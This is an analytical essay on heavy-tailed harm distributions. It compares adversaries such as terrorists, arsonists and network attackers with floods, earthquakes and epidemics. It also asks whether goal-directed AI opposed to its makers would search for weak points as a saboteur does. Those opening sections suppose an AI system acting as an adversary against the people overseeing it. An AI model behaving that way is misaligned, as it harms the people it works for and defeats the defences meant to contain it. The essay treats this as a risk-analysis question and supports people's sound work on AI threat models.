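# Do intelligent adversaries cause heavier-tailed harm than natural hazards, and would goal-directed AI be one of them?

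## The claim, and the ideas needed to test it

Unlike a flood, a saboteur looks for the lowest part of the levee before acting. Risk analysts, who estimate for governments and insurers how often disasters happen and how bad they get, have long treated terrorism and hacking separately from storms and earthquakes for this reason. For example, *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to "an adverse interested party", and finds that a defender should divide a limited budget differently in the two cases.

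A stronger claim is that an opponent's search for weak points makes the largest harms more likely relative to the small ones, as well as changing where the damage falls. If so, an AI system that pursued goals its makers oppose should resemble a saboteur more than a flood, and the accidents AI has caused so far would be a poor guide to the worst it could do. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "more likely relative to the small ones" means, which is a question about the tails of distributions.

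### Heavy tails and their exponents

The tail of a distribution of harm covers the rare, large events. Statisticians call the tail heavy if the chance of an event larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Earthquake deaths have a heavy tail. The worst earthquake in a century can kill thousands of times as many people as an ordinary one, while nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, because human height has a light tail.

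The usual model is the power law, or Pareto tail, in which the chance of an event larger than x is proportional to x^(−a). A smaller tail exponent, a, means a heavier tail. An event ten times larger is about 32 times rarer if a is 1.5, but only 5 times rarer if a is 0.7. The gap widens with size. Of 1,000 events above some threshold, about one will exceed a hundred times the threshold if a is 1.5, and about 40 will if a is 0.7. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) fits an exponent of 0.7 to losses of identity data with more than 70,000 victims.

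The variance is infinite when a is 2 or below, and the mean is also infinite when a is 1 or below. Chen and Wang (2024) begin *Infinite-mean models in risk management* by addressing the objection that real losses are finite, since there are only so many people to kill and so much money to lose. They answer that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that the average of past losses need not settle as the record gets longer, because occasionally one event outweighs everything before it.

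Published exponents come in two conventions, and mixing them up is an easy way to get a comparison between terrorists and earthquakes wrong. Some authors report a itself. Others report the exponent of the density, the curve that gives the relative frequency of events close to size x, and that number is a + 1. A density exponent of 1.8 therefore means a = 0.8 and an infinite mean, while a reader who took 1.8 for a would conclude that the mean was finite. (Insurance papers often give a shape parameter equal to 1/a, for which larger means heavier.)

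An alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. Over a limited range the two look alike. If harm is lognormal and its natural logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the frequency falls by a factor of about 12 from events above 10 to events above 100, 39 from 100 to 1,000, and 134 from 1,000 to 10,000. Under a power law, the factor would be the same each time. The lognormal still has a heavy tail by the definition above, but its mean and variance are finite and it has no single exponent, so fitting a power law to it gives a smaller exponent *a* in the middle of the data than at the far end. Two hazards can then seem to differ only because the analysts started their fits at different sizes.

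Even where the power law is the right model, its exponent, a, is estimated from few events. The Hill estimator, a standard method, takes the k largest events, divides each by the smallest of them, averages the natural logarithms of those ratios, and inverts the average. Chen and Wang suggest setting k at roughly 1 to 5 percent of the sample. The standard error is about a divided by the square root of k. A record of 500 attacks therefore supplies perhaps 25 usable events, and an estimate of a = 1 from them has a 95 percent margin of about 0.4 either way, so the mean could be finite or infinite. To distinguish a hazard with an exponent of 1.0 from one with an exponent of 1.2, an analyst would need roughly 235 extreme events of each kind, or 4,700 events in each record. The estimates for earthquake losses that Chen and Wang cite also range from 0.6 to 1.5, so there is no single natural-hazard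 exponent to compare attacks against.

### Passive hazards, adversaries and the cases between them

A passive hazard is a source of harm whose behaviour does not depend on where victims are weak or how they defend themselves. An adversary is an agent that pursues ends its victim opposes, chooses actions based on their expected effect on the victim, and revises those actions when the defence changes. *Validating Computer Security Methods* (Roque, 2017) takes a version of this distinction from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who remarked that a physicist need not fear that nature will discover his methods and change its policy. Soldiers and game players do have to fear this from their opponents.

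Roque's example is a botanist in a wildlife park. Staying close to high ground protects her from floods, which don't adapt to the precaution. But if she stays close to a truck to protect herself from a tiger, the tiger may learn to creep in between her and the truck. The definition doesn't require malice. The tiger attacks out of hunger, and it qualifies because its goals conflict with hers and it learns. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), which gives the personal views of two Federal Reserve researchers, draws much the same distinction between cyber accidents, whose triggers don't depend on the defender's architecture, and cyber attacks, in which the attacker chooses the trigger as a best response to that architecture.

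A flood, like a saboteur, can do its damage at a weak point, because water gets in at the lowest part of the levee. Gordon Woo's *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, written at the catastrophe-modelling firm Risk Management Solutions, cites an engineers' adage that an earthquake will expose the weakest link in a building. Woo also compares al-Qaeda's choice of targets to water taking the path of least resistance. But he notes that earthquakes are no more likely under the weakest buildings, whereas the most vulnerable of several prize targets may have the highest chance of attack.

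The test is to change the defence, leave everything else the same, and see whether the place, time or form of the next event changes. Raising a levee doesn't change the day the river crests. Woo (2013), in *Comparative Risk Assessment of Terrorism and Natural Hazards*, describes a case in which protecting one person changed the target. In 2004 the politician Ayaan Hirsi Ali had police protection in the Netherlands, so Mohammed Bouyeri instead killed Theo van Gogh, the maker of the film *Submission*, who was a soft target.

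Some hazards are neither passive nor adversarial. A virus evolving under treatment is not passive, because the drug changes which strains spread by killing the ones it can. But the virus is not an adversary either, because its mutations arise without regard to their effect on the patient. Evolution involves no planning, so it cannot hold a resistant strain back until the hospitals are full. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, which sorts the causes of past disasters, puts self-replicating organisms in a separate group from natural events and coordinated humans, which seems right. The virus also shows that a hazard can make its own past record obsolete without any intelligence behind it.

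Arson is only partly adversarial, because the arsonist controls just the starting conditions. He chooses the building, the hour and perhaps a dry and windy day. After that the fire burns as one started by lightning would, and it does not change course to evade the fire brigade.

A computer worm that spreads blindly after release has the same structure. Its author chose a flaw to exploit, and if many machines share that flaw, the result is a common-mode failure, in which many units fail together for one reason. Once running, however, the worm tries addresses regardless of whose they are. Nagaraj and Lee list the self-propagating worm in a table of accidental events, which fits how it spreads but leaves out the worm author's choice of flaw. If the author responds to patches by writing a new version, the campaign is adversarial even though each release is passive.

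A burglar who tries every door is an adversary, even though he knows nothing about the locks and can look like a flood pressing on every metre of levee. He picks the street for what he expects to gain, moves on from a locked door, and may come back with a crowbar if he finds no open one. But he looks for the easiest way in rather than the greatest harm, and the house behind an open door may hold little of value. It is far from obvious that this kind of search makes the tail of harm any heavier.

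### The argument in four steps

With those terms the claim about AI can be set out as an argument:

1. Adversaries look for weak points.
2. Looking for weak points makes the tail of harm heavier than a passive hazard's.
3. Goal-directed AI, meaning a system that selects actions by how well they serve an outcome and finds new means when something blocks the first, would do the same if its goals were opposed to ours.
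4. So the record of AI accidents understates the largest harms that AI could do.

Insurers already build the first step into their models. The magazine CFO dates Woo's first terrorism model to 2002 and quotes him as saying then that the methods for natural catastrophes were "simply not up to the challenge". Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS, 2013) state the modelling premise that terrorists "seek to maximize loss, subject to security changes". That is a reasonable description of al-Qaeda, but it is wrong for burglars, who make up a large share of attackers.

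The argument depends mostly on its second step, which does not follow from the first. An attacker who always chooses the most valuable target is predictable, and a defender can use that. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) measures how much good a limited defence does, which it calls defensibility, for ten cities with very unequal expected property losses. Defensibility averaged 53 percent over ten levels of defence against an attacker who strikes the undefended city with the greatest expected loss, but was below 9 percent against attacks that fell on the cities at random. A defender can therefore do most about the deliberate attacker's largest attacks, which make up the tail, although this does not make him less harmful than chance. In Woo's own targeting model, too, the attacker's best choice shifts away from the most attractive targets once the defender has fortified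 them.

For the third step, *Adversarial attacks and optimal control* applies the distinction between random and adversarial environments to AI safety, from small manipulated inputs up to existential risk. Its first example is the property company Zillow, discussed without inside knowledge of the company. Zillow relied on automatic estimates of house prices that looked good on average. Sellers with better information picked out the deals that were bad for Zillow, so the good average did not protect it. The essay also discusses mathematical results showing that the probability of total failure shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Those results assume a random environment, and each further try adds exposure when someone else has better information. The sellers were people, so whether an AI system would choose as they did needs separate evidence.

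The fourth step concerns a general mistake that Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They think it is one reason why analysts of advanced AI cannot even list the catastrophes they want to assign probabilities to. Their point holds even if AI is not an adversary, because any new technology has a short record, including an entirely passive one. The fourth step could therefore be true even if the second and third are both false.

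### Three meanings of "heavier"

The second step can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

Most literally, a heavier tail means a smaller exponent. Suppose a passive hazard has a = 1.5, and an adversary causes as many events above some threshold but has a = 1.2. Above ten times that threshold, the adversary's events are about twice as common as the hazard's. Above a thousand times the threshold they are about eight times as common, and above a million times, about 63 times as common. This ratio keeps growing as long as the power law holds.

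Alternatively, the exponent may stay the same while large events of every size become more frequent. If search doubled the harm of every event and a remained 1.5, events above any given large size would be 2.8 times as common, whether that size was a thousand deaths or a million. The largest harms would be no more frequent relative to the merely large ones, so the strong claim as worded would be false.

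Or the claim may mean that past data cannot reveal the tail, because the opponent adapts. The record shows what attackers did against past defences, but future attacks will depend on the defences in place at the time. On this reading, the claim need not imply anything about the shape of the recorded distribution.

Woo comes close to claiming a smaller exponent. He writes that targeting depends on vulnerability, which creates a feedback that "would tend to escalate the loss potential", and that before September 11 al-Qaeda's attention to loss would have skewed the distribution towards heavy losses. But he gives no exponent for that distribution or for any natural hazard, and a higher rate of attacks of every size would fit his words about as well. He also expects the feedback to weaken when security services put the attackers under pressure.

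Nagaraj and Lee have a theorem that looks more like a proof of the claim. Their attacker can shift the distribution of losses in any direction, but uses more of a budget the further the new distribution is from the old. The best shift multiplies the weight on a loss of size z by exp(cz), where c grows with the budget, so harmful jumps become both more frequent and more severe. In their formula, the probability of a loss falls exponentially with its size at some rate b, and the attack slows that rate to b − c. The new tail is heavier in a loose sense, but it is still exponential, and exponential tails don't count as heavy. If losses follow a power law instead, exp(cz) outgrows any power of z, so the attacker's payoff is infinite however small the budget, and the theorem gives no finite answer about a. The result also follows more or less directly from the assumption that the attacker can use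 this kind of budget to make large losses more likely. Nagaraj and Lee describe the work as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative.

These works mostly assume the smaller exponent. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) gives an early reason to doubt it. The paper finds an exponent *a* between 1 and 2 for material damage from cybercrime and places it "in the same range as natural catastrophes", while noting that humans carry out the attacks.

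Nagaraj and Lee defend the hidden tail more explicitly, arguing that the history of cyber incidents is uninformative about a system-wide attack "for incentive reasons rather than small-sample ones". Most incidents come from criminals who want money and prefer soft, peripheral targets. An attacker who wants disruption would go for the system that everyone shares, but such attackers contribute little to the record, so collecting more of the same incidents does not help. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, also argue that an attacker differs from a tornado because he can use the defender's allocation of resources to decide where to strike, and his choice depends on information that the defender may not have. They were answering Barry Ezell and colleagues, who had held that all probabilities are conditional on current knowledge and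 that terrorism involves "no fundamental difference" in this respect from natural hazards. Both sides can be partly right, since a defender can always assign a probability to the next attack. The dispute is over whether that probability is still meaningful after the attacker has seen the defence.

The significance of the fourth step depends on which meaning is correct. If adversaries only raise the rate, estimates from a record of passive AI failures are wrong by a constant factor. If they lower the exponent, the estimates are wrong by a factor that grows with the size of the event. In either case, the error should shrink as incidents from goal-directed systems enter the record. If the opponent adapts, the error need not shrink, because each change of defence makes earlier incidents a worse guide. This last possibility is the most alarming and the hardest to check, because it is as consistent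 with a record of little harm as with one of great harm. It can be tested mainly where someone changes a defence and then tracks where the next attacks occur.

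## What searching for weak points does to the distribution of harm

Suppose a town has fifty buildings. Lightning sets fire to one at random, while an arsonist who knows the town picks the one that will burn worst. If the harm from a fire follows a power law, the arsonist's fires will be much larger on average than those set by lightning. But in the simplest case the two tails have the same exponent, so a larger average doesn't imply a smaller exponent.

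### The worst of n sites

Let F(x) be the chance that a fire in any one building does harm of x or less. The arsonist picks the building where a fire would do the most harm, so his fire does x or less only if no building's fire would do more. If there are n buildings and their harms are independent, this has probability F(x)^n, so his fire does more than x with probability 1 − F(x)^n. For very large x, this is about n times the chance for a single building, because a town seldom has two buildings where a fire would do that much harm.

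If a = 1.5 and harm is measured in units of the smallest fire, a lightning fire has a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding 100, since 100^(−1.5) is 0.001. For one of the arsonist's fires, the chance is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9 percent. The chances of exceeding 1,000 are 0.003 percent for lightning and 0.16 percent for the arsonist. The arsonist's chance is about fifty times larger at both sizes, so the exponent for his fires is still 1.5.

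In the far tail, choosing the worst building has the same effect as multiplying the harm of every fire by n^(1/a), which here is 13.6. The average harm rises from 3 to about 36, but far out in the tail, larger fires are as common relative to smaller ones whether or not someone chooses the building.

An analyst could easily mistake this for a smaller exponent. Between 10 and 100, the arsonist's chance falls only by a factor of 16, from 80 percent to 4.9 percent, because he is already likely to find a building bad enough to reach 10. A power law fitted over that range has an exponent of about 1.2. The analyst would report that arson has a heavier tail than lightning, but the difference in exponents would disappear once the record included enough larger fires.

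Search does much less when harm has a light tail. If harm is exponential with an average of 1, the harm at the worst of n sites exceeds a large x with a probability of about n·e^(−x), or e^(−(x − ln n)). The tail moves to the right by ln n, about 3.9 for fifty sites, and keeps its shape. Going from fifty sites to 2,500 adds another 3.9 to exponential harm, but it multiplies power-law harm by another 13.6. So search makes a heavy tail worse when sites already differ enormously, but a fixed amount of search can't produce a heavy tail from sites that are much alike.

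An arsonist who burns all fifty buildings causes harm above a very large x about as often as one who burns only the building whose loss would do the most harm. This follows from a known result, restated in *Probabilities of large values for sums of i.i.d. non-negative random variables* (2021), that the largest term in a sum of independent heavy-tailed terms determines the tail of the sum. In the far tail, knowing which target would cause the most harm is therefore nearly as dangerous as being able to attack them all.

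The derivation assumes that the attacker knows how much harm each site would yield and wants to cause as much as possible. If he identifies the worst site one time in five and otherwise picks at random, the multiplier drops from 50 to about 11. If the fifty buildings share a design and would all burn alike, he gains nothing by choosing among them. The burglar who tries every door causes the same distribution of harm as random selection would, unless easy doors tend to go with valuable contents. How much he adds to the tail depends on that correlation, and the same would be true of an optimizer with a misspecified objective.

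### When some attackers search much harder than others

Real attackers differ in how much they search. One may take the first target he thinks of, while another spends years on reconnaissance. Let N be an attacker's search effort, the number of sites he examines before choosing one, and suppose that N has its own power-law tail with exponent b.

About one site in x^a has harm above x, so an attacker must examine roughly x^a sites to have a good chance of finding one. The share of attackers who examine at least that many is (x^a)^(−b), or x^(−ab). Attackers who examine fewer sites sometimes find one too, but when b is below 1 they add only an amount of the same order. The exponent of harm is therefore ab. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the exponent is 0.75, so the attackers' harm has an infinite mean even though the mean harm at a random site is 3.

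If b is above 1, the average search effort is finite and the exponent stays at a. The chance of exceeding x is then about the average effort multiplied by the chance at a single site, as it would be if every attacker examined the same number of sites. *Weighted maxima and sums of non-stationary random length sequences in heavy-tailed models* (2022) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, maxima and sums over a random number of heavy-tailed terms keep the tail index of the terms.

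The table compares the cases for a = 1.5. In the last column, the share of attackers who examine at least n sites is n^(−0.5), so half examine three or fewer and one in a hundred examines 10,000 or more.

| Harm above | Random site | Worst of 50 sites | Worst site found, unequal search (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 80% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 0.16% | 1.0% |
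| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 0.18% |

The unequal attackers cause harm above 10 much less often than attackers who always examine fifty sites, but they cause harm above 10,000 about 35 times as often. A few very persistent attackers account for most of those extreme cases. A short record might contain none of them, which would make the group look fairly harmless.

An attacker can examine only as many sites as exist, so the tail returns to its original exponent beyond some size of harm. With M sites, this happens at harms of around M^(1/a), which is about 460 for 10,000 sites and 10,000 for a million sites. This limit makes the mean finite, but the tail is still heavier at all sizes below that point, a range that may include every recorded event.

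An exponent b below 1 is a strong assumption, because it means that average search effort would be infinite if the number of sites were unlimited. Human scouts have limited time, so the assumption is hard to believe for them except over a limited range. It is more plausible when examining another target takes almost no effort, as when a program does it. Models of how terrorist groups grow may supply a value of b for one class of attacker, but the mathematics gives no reason to expect b to be below 1 rather than above it.

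### Barriers and ceilings

Designers usually put several safeguards in front of the worst outcomes. If three barriers each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion. An attacker who beats each barrier one time in ten gets through all three once in 1,000 attempts. Each barrier is 100 times more likely to fail against him than by chance, so all three together are a million times more likely to fail.

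These are chances per try, and there are usually many more opportunities for an accident than there are attacks. A plant with a million demands a year would have an accident about once in 1,000 years, while at ten attacks a year, one would succeed about once a century, so the yearly rates differ by a factor of ten.

Barriers can also give attacks a lower exponent than accidents. Suppose designers add one barrier for every tenfold increase in the harm at stake. Accidents then reach a harm of 10^k with probability 10^(−3k), which is a power law with a = 3. Attackers reach it with probability 10^(−k), so their exponent is 1 and their mean harm is infinite. This holds even if all attackers are equally capable, but it assumes they are as likely to get through the inner barriers as the outer ones, and designers presumably make the inner barriers stronger.

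Barriers may not fail independently in either accidents or attacks. A single flood can disable both the main pump and its backup, so accidents get past several barriers more often than multiplying the separate failure rates suggests. Attackers' successes are probably correlated too. If one attacker in ten can beat all three barriers and the rest can beat none, each barrier still fails one time in ten, but one attack in ten succeeds, rather than the one in 1,000 expected if failures were independent.

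Attackers can also exceed a level of harm that accidents rarely reach. In March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Tenerife and 583 people died, still the highest toll of any aviation accident. The two planes had 644 people on board, so the toll was close to the maximum for such a collision. On 11 September 2001 hijackers deliberately flew airliners into occupied buildings and killed nearly 3,000 people, most of whom had not been on the planes. An airliner could hit a full office tower by accident, but this is unlikely because pilots steer away from towers and towers cover very little ground.

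Two events are too few to estimate a tail exponent, and this comparison is between one collision and four coordinated hijackings. The main change was in where the tail ends. An analyst in 2000 with a complete record of aviation accidents would have had good reason to think that about 600 deaths was near the maximum.

### Hubs and shared flaws

The best-known demonstration that the choice of target matters is *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000), which compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One was a random graph, in which most nodes had close to the average of four links. The other was a "scale-free" network, in which the number of links per node followed a power law with a = 2 (a density exponent of 3).

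The worst-of-n result also explains the difference between the scale-free network and the random graph. Among 10,000 nodes, the best-connected one should have about 200 links under the scale-free network's power law, compared with about 14 in the random graph. An attacker with a map therefore has much more to gain from using it in the scale-free network.

Albert and colleagues removed nodes from a scale-free network and a random graph, either at random or starting with the most connected. In the scale-free network, removing a random 5 percent of the nodes left the average length of the shortest path between two nodes unchanged, while removing the most connected 5 percent doubled it. In the random graph, the order of removal made no substantial difference. The scale-free network fell apart into small pieces after losing 18 percent of its nodes when the most connected went first. Under random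 removal, it shrank slowly as single nodes dropped off, with only a faint sign of a breaking point at around 75 percent. They reported that the random graph broke up at about 28 percent either way.

They also ran the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each representing a separately administered network. Removing 2.5 percent of the nodes at random had no effect on path length, but removing the most connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it, and removing about 3 percent this way broke the map into disconnected pieces. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up when the most connected 6.7 percent were removed. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* later found the same contrast between random failure and attack using a different measure of how easily nodes reach each other, and reviews such as *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) still report this contrast.

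Some of this needs correcting. *Nature* published an *Erratum* to the paper in 2001, and the figure of 28 percent for random failure conflicts with a formula in Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*. Under that formula, a random graph breaks up once random failure has removed a fraction 1 − 1/k of its nodes, where k is the average number of links per node. For k = 4 that is 75 percent. According to the review, attack still breaks a network with fewer removals than random failure does, even when links are spread fairly evenly. The theory supports the original finding for scale-free networks. If the tail exponent of the number of links per node is below 2, so that the variance is infinite, the share of nodes that must fail at random to break up the network approaches 100 percent as the network grows.

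The more serious objection is that the physical Internet isn't structured like the model. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (*The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, 2005) examined the published design of Abilene, an American academic backbone that linked routers in 11 cities, and found no highly connected hubs in its core. A router can process only so much traffic, so a router with very many links must have slow links. Such routers belong at the edge of the network, where losing one cuts off only local users. They argue that commercial networks follow the same design for the same reasons.

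Doyle and colleagues showed that a power law in the number of links is not enough to create a weak point. They drew several small networks whose nodes had exactly the same numbers of links. One had its hubs in the middle, as the scale-free models do. Another had them at the edge, as Abilene does, and could carry about a hundred times as much traffic. They then deleted routers one after another, choosing those whose loss would do the most damage. Even after heavy damage, the network with hubs at the edge carried more traffic than the one with hubs in the middle did intact. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* likewise distinguishes between having highly connected nodes and having nodes that hold the network together.

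Some of the 2000 paper's results survive this correction. The correction concerns routers, while the Internet map that Albert and colleagues used showed whole administrative networks. Their simulations also remain valid for networks that do depend on central hubs, but an attacker would have to know that he was facing such a network. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* points out that nobody has a complete map of the Internet's connections, but it also finds that distributed attacks with no global map can sometimes do almost as much damage as an attack with perfect information.

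Doyle and colleagues argue that the Internet's real weakness is in handling components that keep running but misbehave, particularly when someone has hijacked the mechanisms that make the network robust. Their examples are worms, viruses and denial-of-service attacks. The Internet's protocols, the shared rules for passing on data, let traffic flow around a component that has stopped working, whether the cause was a fault or an attack. But since every component must follow the same protocols, an attack that works against one may work against many.

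An attacker gains nothing by choosing between identical systems, but can use one discovery against all of them. Identical systems can therefore lead to common-mode failure. Suppose that each of 1,000 machines fails on 1 percent of days. If they fail independently, about ten are down on an average day, and thirty or more are down less than once in a million days. If they all share one flaw that takes effect on 1 percent of days, all 1,000 are down on one day in a hundred. The average is still ten, so the expected harm is the same, but the tail is much heavier.

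Suppose the number of failed units has a power-law tail, while the harm per unit averages μ and has a much lighter tail. Robert and Segers show in *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms* that the total harm then exceeds x about as often as the number of failed units exceeds x/μ, so the total has the same exponent as the number of failed units. This holds even if the number of failed units is correlated with the harm at each, provided that the exponent for harm per unit is more than 1 larger than the exponent for the number of units. A heavy tail in losses from computer worms could therefore reflect how unevenly software is spread across the world's machines more than anything about the people who write them.

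A defective update can cause a common-mode failure without an attacker. But accidental flaws occur in both obscure and popular software, while an attacker can search for flaws in the most widely used product. If he compares a fixed number of products, he makes very large harms more likely but doesn't change the tail exponent, as in the example of the fifty buildings.

### Heavy tails with no attacker

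Careful design can also produce a power law, even if nobody is looking for weak points. In the late 1990s, Carlson and Doyle proposed *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, which uses a model forest on a square grid. Each site holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one site, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks are likely to land and arranges the trees and firebreaks to maximize the yield, which is the average density of trees left after one spark.

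The best layout has many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Fires are therefore frequent but small in the first area, and rare but very large in the second, where there are few firebreaks to stop them. Balancing the size of each enclosed patch against its chance of catching fire gives fire sizes a power-law tail, even when the distribution of sparks has a light tail. To show this, Carlson and Doyle used the tail of a bell curve for the sparks. They got a power law both from an exact optimum over straight firebreaks and from a cruder procedure that added one tree at a time wherever it helped most.

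The result depends on the designer knowing where sparks are likely to land but not where the next one will. If he knew where the next spark would land, he would leave that site empty and nothing would burn. If sparks were equally likely everywhere, he would make all the patches the same size. The result also depends on his caring only about the average outcome. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solved the model mathematically and then made the designer averse to large losses. The power law disappeared and disastrous fires became far rarer. More generally, according to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), the designer's objectives and constraints determine whether the result is a power law or some other heavy-tailed distribution.

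In this model, a design can be good despite having a heavy tail. The optimized forest has more trees to burn than a random forest, but its fires are much smaller on average. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011), which extends the model to many self-interested landowners, lists a high exponent among the typical features of such designs, so their largest fires are comparatively rare.

The optimized forest is fragile in ways that a random forest is not. If one tree grows in a firebreak, fire can spread to the next patch. If the designer planned for sparks distributed along a bell curve and they start to land uniformly, larger fires become more common than smaller ones. An arsonist with a map would do more damage than uniform sparks, since he could light the largest patch every time. The designer left that patch large because lightning rarely struck there. A designer who expected arson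 would make the patches equal in size, but would lose more trees to lightning. A system tuned to the record of a passive hazard may therefore be weakest where that hazard has done the least damage.

Carlson and Doyle stress that the model doesn't realistically represent any particular system, including forests, but they see the same features in power grids and computer networks. They argue that design also plays a surprisingly large role in natural disasters, citing a report that attributes rising losses to the concentration of people and buildings in high-risk areas. If so, the tail of earthquake losses partly reflects where people chose to build. A heavy tail in losses from attacks might likewise come from how the victims built their systems, so an analyst can't infer an intelligent attacker from the shape of the loss distribution.

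## Terrorism and war compared with natural disasters

If searching for weak points lowered the tail exponent, a, deaths from terrorist attacks would have a smaller exponent than deaths from earthquakes or storms. Published estimates mostly show the opposite. The exponent is about 1.4 for single terrorist attacks and about 0.5 for earthquakes. But the exponent for whole wars is close to that for earthquakes, so the comparison depends a good deal on what counts as one event.

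### Terrorist attacks

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analyses a database of more than 28,000 attacks in 187 countries between 1968 and June 2006, including 9,101 that killed at least one person. Each entry covers one target in one city on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 count as three entries.

A power law usually describes only the larger events, so the analyst has to decide where the tail begins. Clauset and colleagues tried a range of starting points, found the exponent that made the recorded deaths most probable for each one, and kept the starting point that gave the closest fit. The tail began at 12 deaths and contained 547 attacks. Its density exponent was 2.38 with a standard error of 0.06, so a is 1.38. The mean is therefore finite and the variance infinite, and attacks ten times as deadly are 24 times rarer.

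*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013) examines how likely the September 11 attack on New York was, given the rest of the record. Clauset and Woodard removed it from a list of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, which left the truck bombings at Sinjar in Iraq, with about 500 deaths, as the largest. They then drew 10,000 random resamples of the remaining attacks, fitted a tail distribution to each, and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would kill 2,749 people or more, the number killed in New York.

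The estimate was 30 percent for a power law starting at ten deaths, and 35 percent when the starting point could vary. It was 19 percent for a stretched exponential, whose tail falls faster than a power law but more slowly than an exponential, and 11 percent for a lognormal. The 90 percent intervals together run from 6 to 67 percent. Above ten deaths, the data were not enough to distinguish the power law from the other two models, although the 2007 paper had rejected the lognormal, so terrorism may not have a power-law tail. But under any of these models, the deadliest attack on record needs no special explanation. Its death toll is therefore not evidence that al-Qaeda chose its targets with unusual care, though it may have done so.

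The same method gave a 19 to 46 percent chance of at least one attack on the scale of September 11 in New York between 2012 and 2021, assuming 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007. Assuming 400 a year, the chance was 4 to 12 percent. The shape of the tail was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the number of attacks.

The exponent varies between kinds of attack. For international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, Clauset and Woodard found a = 0.93, which implies an infinite mean. This is the closest result to what Woo expected of al-Qaeda. However, the fit includes attacks with as few as one death, so it mostly describes ordinary cross-border attacks. The exponent also depends on which attacks the database includes. It was around 1 before 1998, when the database left out many domestic attacks, and around 1.5 once the database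 covered them more fully.

Counting injuries as well as deaths, Clauset and colleagues found that a also varied by weapon, from 1.6 for knives and 1.5 for explosives to 0.9 for fire, which keeps spreading after the attacker leaves. The figure for chemical and biological weapons was 0.5, but it rests on 19 attacks, and the casualty count for the largest, the sarin attack in Tokyo, is too high. In the rich countries of the OECD a was 1.02, compared with 1.51 elsewhere. Clauset and colleagues suggest that industrial societies may make larger attacks possible or may attract them for political reasons. Neither explanation is specifically about weak points, though the first could include them.

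### Disasters and epidemics

*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) applies the same method to natural disasters and wars. For disasters between 1900 and 2013, it reports a = 0.51 for earthquakes with more than 1,000 deaths and 0.65 for storms with more than 100. For disasters of every kind with more than 5,000 deaths, including droughts and epidemics, a is 0.48. The standard errors are 0.05 or less, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between these values and terrorism's 1.38. If the power law holds that far, about one in ten earthquakes above the 1,000-death threshold kills at least 100 times that number. For terrorist attacks above their own threshold, the figure is about one in 575.

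An earlier comparison, *Natural disasters, casualties and power laws* (Becerra, Johnson and colleagues, 2006), had a similar result. It found power laws in casualties from disasters between 1980 and 2005, both worldwide and on most continents, with slopes "much smaller than those for modern wars and terrorism". The researchers left the reason as an open question. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti give the study's density exponents as roughly 1.6 to 2.1, which puts a between 0.6 and 1.1.

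Natural hazards also differ among themselves. Nishenko and Barton (1995), in *Scaling Laws for Natural Disaster Fatalities*, a preliminary report of the US Geological Survey (USGS), compared four hazards in the United States during the twentieth century. Their slopes describe the chance of exceeding a given size, so they are already values of a. Earthquakes and hurricanes had slopes of 0.4 to 0.6, while floods and tornadoes had slopes of 1.3 to 1.4. (A caption in USGS's *Natural Disasters*, a web fact sheet, names tornadoes in both groups. The 1995 report shows that the first mention should be hurricanes.)

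These slopes make a large difference to how often deadly disasters occur. A flood killing at least 10 people occurred about every six months, and a comparable hurricane about every two years. At 1,000 deaths, hurricanes are the more frequent, with an estimated 16 years between them and 250 between floods. Terrorism's exponent, 1.38, is about the same as that of American floods and tornadoes. Nishenko and Barton fitted straight lines to logarithmic plots, a method that Clauset and colleagues warn gives biased exponents, but the bias would have to be very large to turn 0.5 into 1.3.

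Some estimates measure money instead of deaths. Chen and Wang cite exponents of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.7 for wind catastrophes, 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear power accidents. So accidents in technology can also have a heavier tail than terrorism, with no opponent involved.

Epidemics, which are neither passive nor adversarial, may have the heaviest tail of all. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics, from 429 BC to Covid-19, that each killed at least about 1,000 people. Using the 25 that killed more than 200,000, it estimates a shape parameter of 1.62 (standard error 0.52), or a = 0.62. The 95 percent interval for a is about 0.4 to 1.7, so these 25 epidemics alone do not rule out a finite mean.

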